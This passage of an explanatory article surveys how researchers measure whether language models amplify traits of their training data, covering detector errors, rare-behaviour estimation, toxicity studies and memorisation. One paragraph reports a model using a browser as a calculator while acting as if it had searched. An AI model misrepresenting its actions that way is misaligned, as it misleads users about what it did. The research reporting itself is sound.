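A detector that is right about 99% of the time therefore makes a tenfold amplification look like a 1.7-fold one. Missed cases distort the ratio much less. If the detector misses the same share of cases in the corpus and the output, and has no false positives, recall cancels out of the ratio. False positives come from the large majority of texts without the trait, so they add almost the same amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1.

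False positives cancel when researchers subtract one rate from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this for a generator's samples and an archive, which can be compared in the same way as a model and its corpus. The measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by $r - f$, where $r$ is the detector's true-positive rate and $f$ is its false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the true difference of 0.9 percentage points shrinks only to 0.8. An imperfect detector distorts ratios much more than differences, so it makes sense to report both.

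These calculations assume that the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on the corpus and on the output. If it doesn't, the measured rates can show amplification where there is none. Suppose the model mirrors the base rate of 0.1% exactly, but the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of web documents and 1% of chatbot replies. The measured rates are then 0.19% and 1.09%, an apparent amplification of 5.7 times.

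Text length is one reason error rates might differ. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested a toxicity detector designed for short texts by splitting web pages into 500-character pieces and using the highest score. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces can flag far more than 1% of long harmless pages this way, because one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole page. Short replies that fit into one piece don't have this problem, so a model that mirrors its training data would seem to suppress toxicity.

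Borderline content can also make a model appear to amplify a behaviour. Dobi and colleagues found that most false positives on Pinterest came close to breaking a rule. If borderline content makes up a larger share of a model's output than of its training data, the output will probably also have a higher rate of false positives.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

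$$\theta = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}.$$

This is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it recovers the true rates in the example above. But it needs a very accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. If the researchers estimate the rate at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected amplification ratio is about 5 instead of 10. If they estimate it at 1.05%, the ratio is about 22, and at 1.1% the corrected base rate is negative. Estimating the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would require checking about 40,000 harmless texts by hand.

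*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a detector is weak, because $r - f$ is then small. Applying one set of error rates to several models assumes that the detector judges them all equally well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it uses an AI judge to compare reviews of scientific papers. It estimates the judge's error rates on pairs that include AI-written reviews, then applies them to pairs written entirely by humans. The paper says this assumption is plausible but untested. An amplification study would make the same assumption if it checked its detector only on a model's output and then used it on web text.

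No correction can help if a weak detector finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, and in one dataset it reported no problems. Without separate human labels, researchers can't use a result of zero to set an upper limit on the true rate.

### How little a zero proves

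Even a perfect detector can miss a rare trait if the sample is too small. If 0.1% of a model's responses show a trait, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 independent responses is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore compatible with a rate of about 0.1%, which would be tenfold amplification if the trait's rate in the training data is 0.01%.

A rate estimated from only a few cases is imprecise. Three cases in 3,000 responses suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. To measure a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, researchers need about 100 cases, which takes about 100,000 responses.

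Zero counts also cause problems in ratios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, replaces the raw rate $K/N$ (cases over samples) with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$ to avoid dividing by zero. This is reasonable when both samples are large, but it would turn zero cases in 3,000 responses into a rate of 0.017%. Against a base rate of 0.001% from a large corpus, that would look like a seventeenfold amplification of a behaviour never observed in the model.

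Williams and colleagues try to predict how often a model will misbehave after its release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and let the new model write its own. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2. Most of this 21-fold gap seems to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one, so test conditions alone can produce what looks like a large amplification.

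Tests still can't reliably detect very rare behaviours. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a test with a million.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have developed several methods for estimating such rates without collecting millions of responses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. They use the probabilities the model gives to each token to calculate the risk, $p$, that each query leads to a harmful sentence, even if no sampled response is harmful. They convert each risk into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend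 it.

One study used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and it assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. The study tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

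An amplification ratio requires the average rate across all queries, not the risk from the worst query. Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance that at least one response to a large set of queries would contain the harmful sentence. This chance is closer to an overall rate, but with 1,000 test queries, the predictions were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied a classic statistical technique called importance sampling. They make a deliberately less safe copy of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and collect responses from the copy. Harmful responses are now common, so each one counts for less. If the original model gives response $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the unsafe copy gives it $q(x)$, the estimated rate from $k$ responses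 is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose 200 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Together they count as a tenth of a case, so the estimated rate is 0.1 in 500, or 1 in 5,000.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first.

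Their experiments also show how much the measured rate depends on sampling and wording. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes of wording mattered even more. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. Sampling many responses to a few prompts can therefore give a precise but unrepresentative output rate.

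*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It doesn't need the model's weights. In one test, the team estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens in reply to a nonsensical prompt. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, which all had at least 492 tokens. They then made small changes to these prompts to produce a new set whose replies were all at least that long. The longest 10% of replies in this set had at least 1,022 tokens, and the longest 10% in the next had at least 2,243. In the last set, about 23% of the replies reached 6,000. The estimated rate is therefore $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.23$, or about 2 in 10,000, from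 only 3,700 replies.

The approach needs intermediate steps, so it works only for behaviours that come in degrees, such as length or repetition. RareTrap also uses artificial prompts, built from random points in the vocabulary space of a second model, and changing that model can shift the estimate by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues stress that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use. They confirmed the method's accuracy only for rates that ordinary sampling could also measure.

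Checking such estimates requires cases where the true rate is known. Xun, Johnson and colleagues created such cases for the benchmark *PosteriorBench* (November 2026). They collected 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and counted simple features such as swear words and Chinese characters. From these they built 21 tasks, with features that occur at rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. They then tested methods for producing rare responses with little computation. A good method should produce the behaviour often, and in the same forms and proportions as when the original model produces it.

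None of the methods was accurate without using a lot of compute. The vector technique that Angell and colleagues used failed to produce the behaviour often enough on 9 of the 21 tasks. The method with the best rate estimates used about 4 million model runs per task and was still off by a factor of three to four on average. Methods based on carefully chosen prompts used much less compute but were off by a factor of 20 or more. The weaker methods mostly underestimated the rate, which in an amplification study would make a model seem to suppress the behaviour.

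The compute-heavy method isn't worth using just to measure a rate. About 3 million of its runs draw ordinary responses from the model. Even if the behaviour occurs in only 1 in 100,000 responses, these runs would contain about 30 cases, and counting them would be enough to estimate the rate with an error of about 18%.

Xun and colleagues used a very small model, responses of at most 50 tokens and features that a text search can find. A method might do better on some other behaviour, but every method did worse on the two harder behaviours they tried, including false claims to have a body.

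### Counting in the corpus

All of these methods estimate the output rate. Estimating the base rate raises other problems, although rarity matters less there because training corpora are so large.

The simplest tool is an exact-string search. Seshadri and colleagues searched LAION's captions with WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), a tool for exploring large text collections. An exact-string search shows without error whether a string is present, and researchers can apply the same rule to the corpus and the output, as Xun and colleagues could have done with their swear words. But a string is rarely the same thing as a trait, as with the keywords "blind" and "Asian". A search can also miss real cases, such as a picture of a president whose caption gives only a name. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring outputs, because the probability of one harmful sentence doesn't include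 the probability of its paraphrases.

Measuring how common a trait such as toxicity is requires a classifier. Mendu and colleagues analysed pages from three large web datasets, Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and classified between 2.1% and 4.1% of them as toxic. They had GPT-4o label 3 million pages, then trained a much smaller model on some of the labels. Chance hardly affects rates measured on samples this large. In a million pages, the standard error of a 3% rate is about 0.02 percentage points.

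The classifiers' mistakes matter far more. On 491 pages judged by humans, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The smaller model had similar scores, but it was tested against GPT-4o's labels rather than human ones, so its errors add to GPT-4o's. It did worst on hate and violence, where it caught 44% of the toxic pages and 41% of its flags were wrong. Many mistakes involved pages that only reported someone else's hateful remarks.

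The 87% figure also doesn't apply to the web as a whole. The team chose the test pages to cover many kinds of harm, and up to a third of them were toxic. If 3% of ordinary pages are toxic and GPT-4o wrongly flags 1% of the others, only about 71% of its flags will be correct.

For traits much rarer than toxicity, a random sample may contain too few cases for people to check. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use an automatic risk score to select more of the suspicious content for labelling, then reduce each item's weight in proportion to how much the score raised its chance of selection. The score affects how many cases they find, but it doesn't bias the estimated rate. This method would also suit a training corpus.

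When the corpus is private, researchers can't do any of this and have to use a proxy, such as a public web crawl, which may have a very different base rate from the developer's filtered and mixed data. If a developer removed 90% of the documents with some trait, a model that mirrored the remaining data would seem to suppress the trait tenfold compared with the raw web, and a model that amplified it tenfold would seem to mirror the web.

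Few people can see both the private data and the proxy, so it is hard to know how large such errors are. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two for prompts, though not for training text. They repeated their predictions using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent private conversations, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The error for a training corpus could be larger, since even public web datasets differ. In Mendu and colleagues' figures, the most toxic of three such datasets has almost twice the toxicity rate of the least toxic, so the choice of proxy alone could nearly double or halve an amplification ratio.

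## Toxic text, from web crawls to 4chan

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure toxic text in both GPT-2's training data and its output. The team used Perspective API, a Google program that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to leave a discussion. They called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

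By this standard, about 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic. OpenAI had built the corpus from web pages that Reddit users recommended, and had already excluded links from a list of offensive forums. The rate was 2.1% in a public replica of the corpus.

### Toxicity without a prompt

Gehman and colleagues also had GPT-2 write short texts of up to 20 tokens without a prompt. They report the chance that at least one of 25 such texts is toxic, which was 33%. If each text is toxic with probability $\theta$, then

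$$1-(1-\theta)^{25} = 0.33,$$

so $\theta$ is about 1.6%.

That is lower than 4.3%, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 suppresses toxicity, because the corpus rate was measured on whole documents and the output rate on 20-token passages. A long document has more room for an insult, but a single insult also affects its score less. In another of the team's experiments, extra training on toxic documents alone raised the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 to 93%, which still means that only about 10% of the texts were toxic. Most 20-token passages in the style of a toxic document are probably harmless, so the mismatch could be large. The detector was also less reliable on GPT-2's writing, agreeing with the researchers' own judgements 80% of the time, compared with 88% for web documents.

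DeepMind made a more direct comparison for Gopher, a family of models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives Perspective scores for the training text and for 25,000 unprompted samples of up to 100 tokens from each model.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.098 | 0.8% |
| 44-million-parameter model | 0.079 | 0.6% |
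| 1.4-billion-parameter model | 0.078 | 0.5% |
| 280-billion-parameter model | 0.075 | 0.4% |

The amplification ratio is about 0.75 for the smallest model and 0.5 for the largest. A rate of 0.4% in 25,000 samples is about 100 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the sampling method might. Like Gehman and colleagues, DeepMind sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This tends to suppress rare kinds of text, as a low temperature does.

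Detector errors also matter at rates below 1%. Computer code was among the highest-scoring parts of the training data, probably because Perspective misjudges it, and this could inflate the base rate. The ratio also assumes that the scored pieces of training text were about as long as the samples. The figures are good evidence against large amplification, but they can't distinguish suppression from mirroring.

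### Toxicity after a toxic prompt

The same models are much more likely to produce toxic text when the prompt is toxic. With 25 attempts at each prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. The largest Gopher model did so for 89% and 38%.

Toxic text clusters, so a model can write mild text without a prompt and toxic text after a toxic prompt without amplifying anything. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, but the rate is 40% for sentences that follow a toxic one and about 0.6% for the rest. A model that mirrors this corpus perfectly will write toxic sentences 1% of the time without a prompt and 40% of the time after a toxic sentence, which is the matched base rate.

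A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of prompts. Because toxic text is rare, Gehman and colleagues collected more of it by taking 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the Perspective scale. They cut each sentence in half to make a prompt, and about 22% of the prompts were toxic. With that mix, the perfect mirror in the example would write toxic sentences about 9% of the time, nine times the overall base rate.

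The Gopher results fit this explanation. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and the rise was steeper in larger models, but on average the continuations almost always scored below the prompt. Larger models are better at predicting text, so they should follow a prompt more closely, and the steeper rise doesn't mean that they are more prone to toxicity in general. Without a prompt, toxicity did not increase with model size.

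Toxic prompts also partly hide the effect of the training data. DeepMind trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered web corpus, and another on its own data. Without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 12% for the C4 model and 19% for the other. After toxic prompts, it was 87% and 91%. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra training on non-toxic documents, the chance fell from 33% to 9% without a prompt, but only from 88% to 59% after toxic prompts. The measure exaggerates this convergence because it can't go above 100%.

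The real second halves of the benchmark's sentences give a biased base rate because the team selected sentences by the toxicity of the whole sentence. A mild first half therefore often comes with a toxic second half, and the toxicity of the two halves is slightly negatively correlated ($r = -0.08$). *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, notes that this selection makes the human continuations of mild prompts unusually toxic. A model that mirrored ordinary web text would thus appear to suppress toxicity. A fair matched base rate would need a random sample of web text.

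Newer models show the same dependence on prompts. Mendu and colleagues had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue passages from web pages. A detector judged each opening and its continuation together, and rated the text toxic for 76% of toxic openings and about 10% of safe ones. These aren't natural output rates either, because the team cut each passage where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. The 76% is also inflated, because a toxic opening could make the whole text count as toxic even if the model added nothing harmful.

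### What toxicity filters cost

Developers have long used toxicity filters, and Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured their effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 after removing every document above a given Perspective score. They measured how much toxic text the models wrote, then fine-tuned them and tested how well they detected toxicity and answered ordinary questions. The table gives percentage changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data.

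| Documents removed | Data left | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

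Removing every document that scored above 0.5 reduced toxic output by only about a third. This doesn't show that the model amplified the little toxicity that remained. Documents below the threshold can still contain toxic sentences, and the test prompts were chosen to draw out toxic or biased text.

The filter also removed 24% of the documents, whereas Mendu and colleagues classified only 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic. Part of the difference may be that Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that still included pages with swear words. The difference also shows how strongly a base rate can depend on the detector and the threshold.

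The losses in question answering may come partly from having less training data, but removing the least toxic 8% of documents also left less data, and scores went up. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, and training was too expensive for the team to repeat the runs many times. The unfiltered C4 model scored 91.2 and 93.1 on the same detection test in two separate sets of results, a larger gap than most of the filters produced.

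Filtering for quality made the models more toxic. Removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4, as judged by a classifier that favours text resembling books and Wikipedia, raised toxic output by 7%. Books may help explain this, because they score highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sexual content. In a separate experiment, removing books from the Pile cut toxic output by 6%.

### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

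Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, extended this work by asking what happens after developers try to make the model less toxic. They trained one-billion-parameter models with the OLMo design on C4, adding posts from the online forum 4chan until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant. They trained two models for each mixture, each on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

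C4 and 4chan differ less in toxicity than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which describes the 4chan collection, reports that 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Combined with Mendu and colleagues' estimate for C4, this suggests that a mixture with 10% 4chan text contains perhaps 5–6% toxic text, up from about 2% without 4chan. This is a rough estimate, because the two sources use different detectors and one counts pages while the other counts posts.

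Before any attempt to reduce toxicity, adding 4chan data made the models more toxic. The team tested them on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' benchmark, and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the clean model scored 41.40 on Toxigen and the model with 10% 4chan data scored 49.50. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 31.15 and 46.08.

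These scores summarise how toxic a model's continuations of selected prompts are. A clean model's score of 41 does not mean that 41% of its ordinary writing is toxic, and dividing the score by the share of toxic training data would not give an amplification ratio. The matched base rate also changes with the training mixture. In C4, a sentence that begins with a slur may come from a news report or a discussion of racism. Once the corpus includes 4chan, the same opening is much more likely to come from someone who means it. A model that perfectly mirrored its training data would therefore become considerably more toxic on these prompts, even if its unprompted output changed little.

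The ranking reversed once the team applied methods for reducing toxicity. They tried prompting the model for respectful text, supervised tuning, preference tuning, and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during generation. The table also gives the cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text.

| Method | Clean: Toxigen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
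|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Supervised tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
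| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Preference tuning reduced the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46 to 13 but barely changed the clean model's. The loss afterwards was almost the same for both. The benefit was greatest with 10–15% 4chan data and declined at 20%. After supervised tuning, the 4chan model was only about two points better on each test, which is weak evidence with two training runs per mixture.

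Steering is harder to judge, because the same strength does more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so it gives the correct next token only about 54% as much probability as before, on a geometric average. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8 versus 20) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is clearer with weak steering. It then matches the clean model with medium steering on RealToxicityPrompts and is less toxic on Toxigen, at a lower loss.

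Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both unsteered models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, that 7.5-point difference could be chance, and the strongly steered 4chan model may also just be worse at giving coherent answers.

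### Why more toxic data might help

The proposed explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model represents many features of text as directions in its internal activations, but it has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled a feature is by its greatest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that changing this feature leaves the others alone, while a value of 1 means that it shares its direction with another feature. If a model has seen little toxic text, its toxicity direction may overlap with something unrelated. Steering away from toxicity would then disturb that as well.

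They first tested this idea in a tiny model with four internal dimensions, which had to learn 12 patterns. The lowest possible average entanglement was 0.43, but the average was typically about 0.8. Patterns with few examples in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples brought their entanglement down towards the average.

In the language models, the team trained a probe on each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, to predict from the head's activations whether people had judged a text toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18) for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, which matters because steering changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes.

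The evidence supports a more separable representation of toxicity, but it doesn't show that this causes the improvement. The average gain of one point is small compared with the changes in toxicity. The probe comparison was also between the clean model and the 25% model, although steering worked best at 10% and less well above that. If separability keeps improving with more toxic data, something else must explain why steering gets worse.

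The style of 4chan posts could also explain the results. Much of the 4chan model's toxicity may be tied to forum slang and formatting, so training it to write like a polite assistant could remove both. The clean model's toxicity would be more evenly spread through ordinary prose and harder to remove this way. Adding toxic text in the style of ordinary web pages to the training data would help separate the two explanations.

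Labelling toxic text might offer some of the same control without adding more toxic text. Li and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier method that labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then asks the model for non-toxic text. The earlier method lowered the Toxigen score to 19 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score at about 30.

### Does the result apply to larger models?

No one seems to have directly replicated Li and colleagues' experiment at a larger scale, and there are reasons to doubt that the same recipe would help a modern model. Their models scored only 31–33% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Results from such weak models can't show whether 4chan data would harm more advanced abilities.

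The amount of training data also differs greatly. The best mixture contained about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. If 2% of a three-trillion-token corpus like Dolma is toxic, it already contains 60 billion toxic tokens, and a larger model has more dimensions in which to separate toxicity from other features. Extra toxic text might then add little. However, the benefit may depend on the share of toxic text in the corpus rather than the amount. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the share and the amount rose together.

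Later work supports the broader claim that pretraining data affects what post-training achieves. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models trained on either ordinary web text or safety-related text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All the models then received the same supervised and preference tuning. Those trained on the safety text lost less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests, with erosion scores of 7.2 rather than 11.8 on one set of requests and 35.7 rather than 51.2 on another. But this study added text about safety, so it doesn't show that toxic text is useful.

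*IF-GUIDE* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output, then suppresses their influence during training. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten compared with an untreated model, and by up to a factor of three compared with methods such as preference tuning. The two studies don't compare their methods directly, but these results show that adding toxic data is not the only way to do better than ordinary preference tuning.

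Li and colleagues also did not test whether their improvement persists after further training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that as few as ten harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining distribution. If the 4chan model reverted completely, its score on RealToxicityPrompts would return to 46, and the clean model's to 31. This is a particular concern for models with public weights, which anyone can train further, and it is relevant to whether developers should filter toxic text at all.

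These experiments will soon be harder to repeat exactly. Gehman's, Longpre's and Li's teams and DeepMind all relied on Perspective API, which will close after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Until then, its scores can still change as Google updates it.

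## Repeated passages and one-off sentences

Exact text is easier to count than toxicity because a string search needs no detector. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character passage appeared in language models' training data. Many passages appear more than once even after developers remove duplicate pages, because different pages share quotations, paragraphs and adverts. The researchers then had the models write without a prompt, counted the passages in the output, and scaled those counts up to the size of the training set. The amplification ratio is the scaled count divided by the count in the training data.

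The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on either C4 or OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training corpus.

### A steep curve below the mirroring line

On average, the models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. Suppose the expected number of generated copies follows a power law, $c\,d^k$, where $d$ is the number of copies in the data and $c$ is a constant. Then

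$$\frac{c \cdot 10^k}{c \cdot 1^k} = 10^k = 1000,$$

so $k = 3$. For a perfect mirror, $k$ would be 1. With an exponent of 3, doubling the copies in the data multiplies the copies in the output by eight. The amplification ratio is $c\,d^3/d = c\,d^2$, so it rises by a factor of four.

A curve can be steep even when the ratio is below 1. The models generated repeated passages far less often than those passages occurred in the data, and they hardly ever generated passages that occurred only once. The table uses an invented value of 0.0001 for $c$ to show how both findings can be true.

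| Copies in the data | Expected copies in the output | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If this curve continued, the ratio would reach 1 at 100 copies, and the model would amplify any passage repeated more often than that. The real models stayed well below the mirroring line, so their curves must either start lower than this one or flatten at higher counts.

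The increase is probably steep partly because the model must get every token right to reproduce a passage. A passage of 100 characters is about 25 tokens. With ten times as many copies in the data, a model should start the passage about ten times as often. If the extra copies also raise the average probability of each token from 75% to 90%, the chance of getting all 25 right rises about 95-fold. Together, the two effects would make the model produce the whole passage about 950 times as often.

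### What makes copying more or less common

The larger model, with 345 million parameters, reproduced more training passages than the 117-million-parameter model at every level of repetition, although the two were trained in nearly the same way.

Sampling methods that favour likely tokens, such as using a low temperature, also led to more copying. A low temperature suppresses rare options, but once a model has started a passage it has memorised, the next word of that passage is usually the most likely option. A low temperature therefore makes the model more likely to continue the passage.

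Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the copying, whether a passage had few copies or many. Extra passes don't change a passage's base rate, so the amplification ratio also roughly tripled. By the cube rule, doubling a passage's copies in the data would quadruple its ratio. These factors are similar, which suggests that the number of times the model trains on a passage matters most. The comparison is rough because the factor of three comes only from the smallest model.

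Removing repeated passages had the largest effect. Kandpal and colleagues took a million samples from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. The first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the second produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained language models on C4 with and without its duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in the original dataset. When a model trained for one pass over that dataset generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of the tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. Removing duplicates by either of two methods reduced this to between 0.14% and 0.19%, and the models were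 no worse at predicting ordinary text.

These figures also give a separate check on the amplification ratio. Repeated passages of 50 tokens or more make up at least 7% of C4. Even if all the copied output came from those passages, their share of the model's output would be only about a quarter of their share of the data. However, the results differ from Kandpal's on the effect of extra passes. After a second pass, copying fell from 1.9% to 1.6% in the model trained on the original C4 but rose slightly in the other two models. With only one training run for each version, it is hard to say why.

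### Copying after a prompt

A model copies much more when the prompt comes from its training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from the Pile and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They deliberately included many highly repeated passages. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of all the passages tested after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points.

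Most of these completions came from memory rather than good guessing. A GPT-Neo model trained on the Pile completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size that had not trained on it completed only about 6%. The 6-billion-parameter model had memorised an estimated 1% or more of the text in a random sample of the Pile without the extra repeated passages.

A 450-token prompt usually identifies a single passage, which nearly always continues the same way in the training data. The matched base rate is therefore close to 100%, so a completion rate of 65% is suppression. The same rate would be an enormous amplification if compared with how often any one passage appears in the whole corpus.

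Greedy decoding produces only one output per prompt, so it can miss passages that a model would sometimes reproduce. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the tested passages from a collection of Enron emails under greedy decoding, but up to 9.0% with repeated sampling. The gap was wider for larger models and for passages with more copies. Differences in method like this probably help explain why earlier estimates of the memorised share of training data range from 0.1% to 10%, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports.

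Carlini and colleagues also found that removing duplicates from C4 reduced copying of passages that had originally appeared up to about 100 times, but not of those that had appeared more than about 400 times. This is probably because the software missed some near-duplicates, and the most common passages had many of them.

### Longer copies from larger models

All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and more recent experiments have found that larger ones can copy far longer passages. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens of web text and public-domain books. At each of several levels of repetition, they included 500 book passages, each 8,192 tokens long. They then gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and decoded greedily.

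| Copies in training | Longest exact copy, 1 billion parameters | Longest exact copy, 8 billion parameters | Passages the 8-billion model copied at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 50 tokens | 2 |
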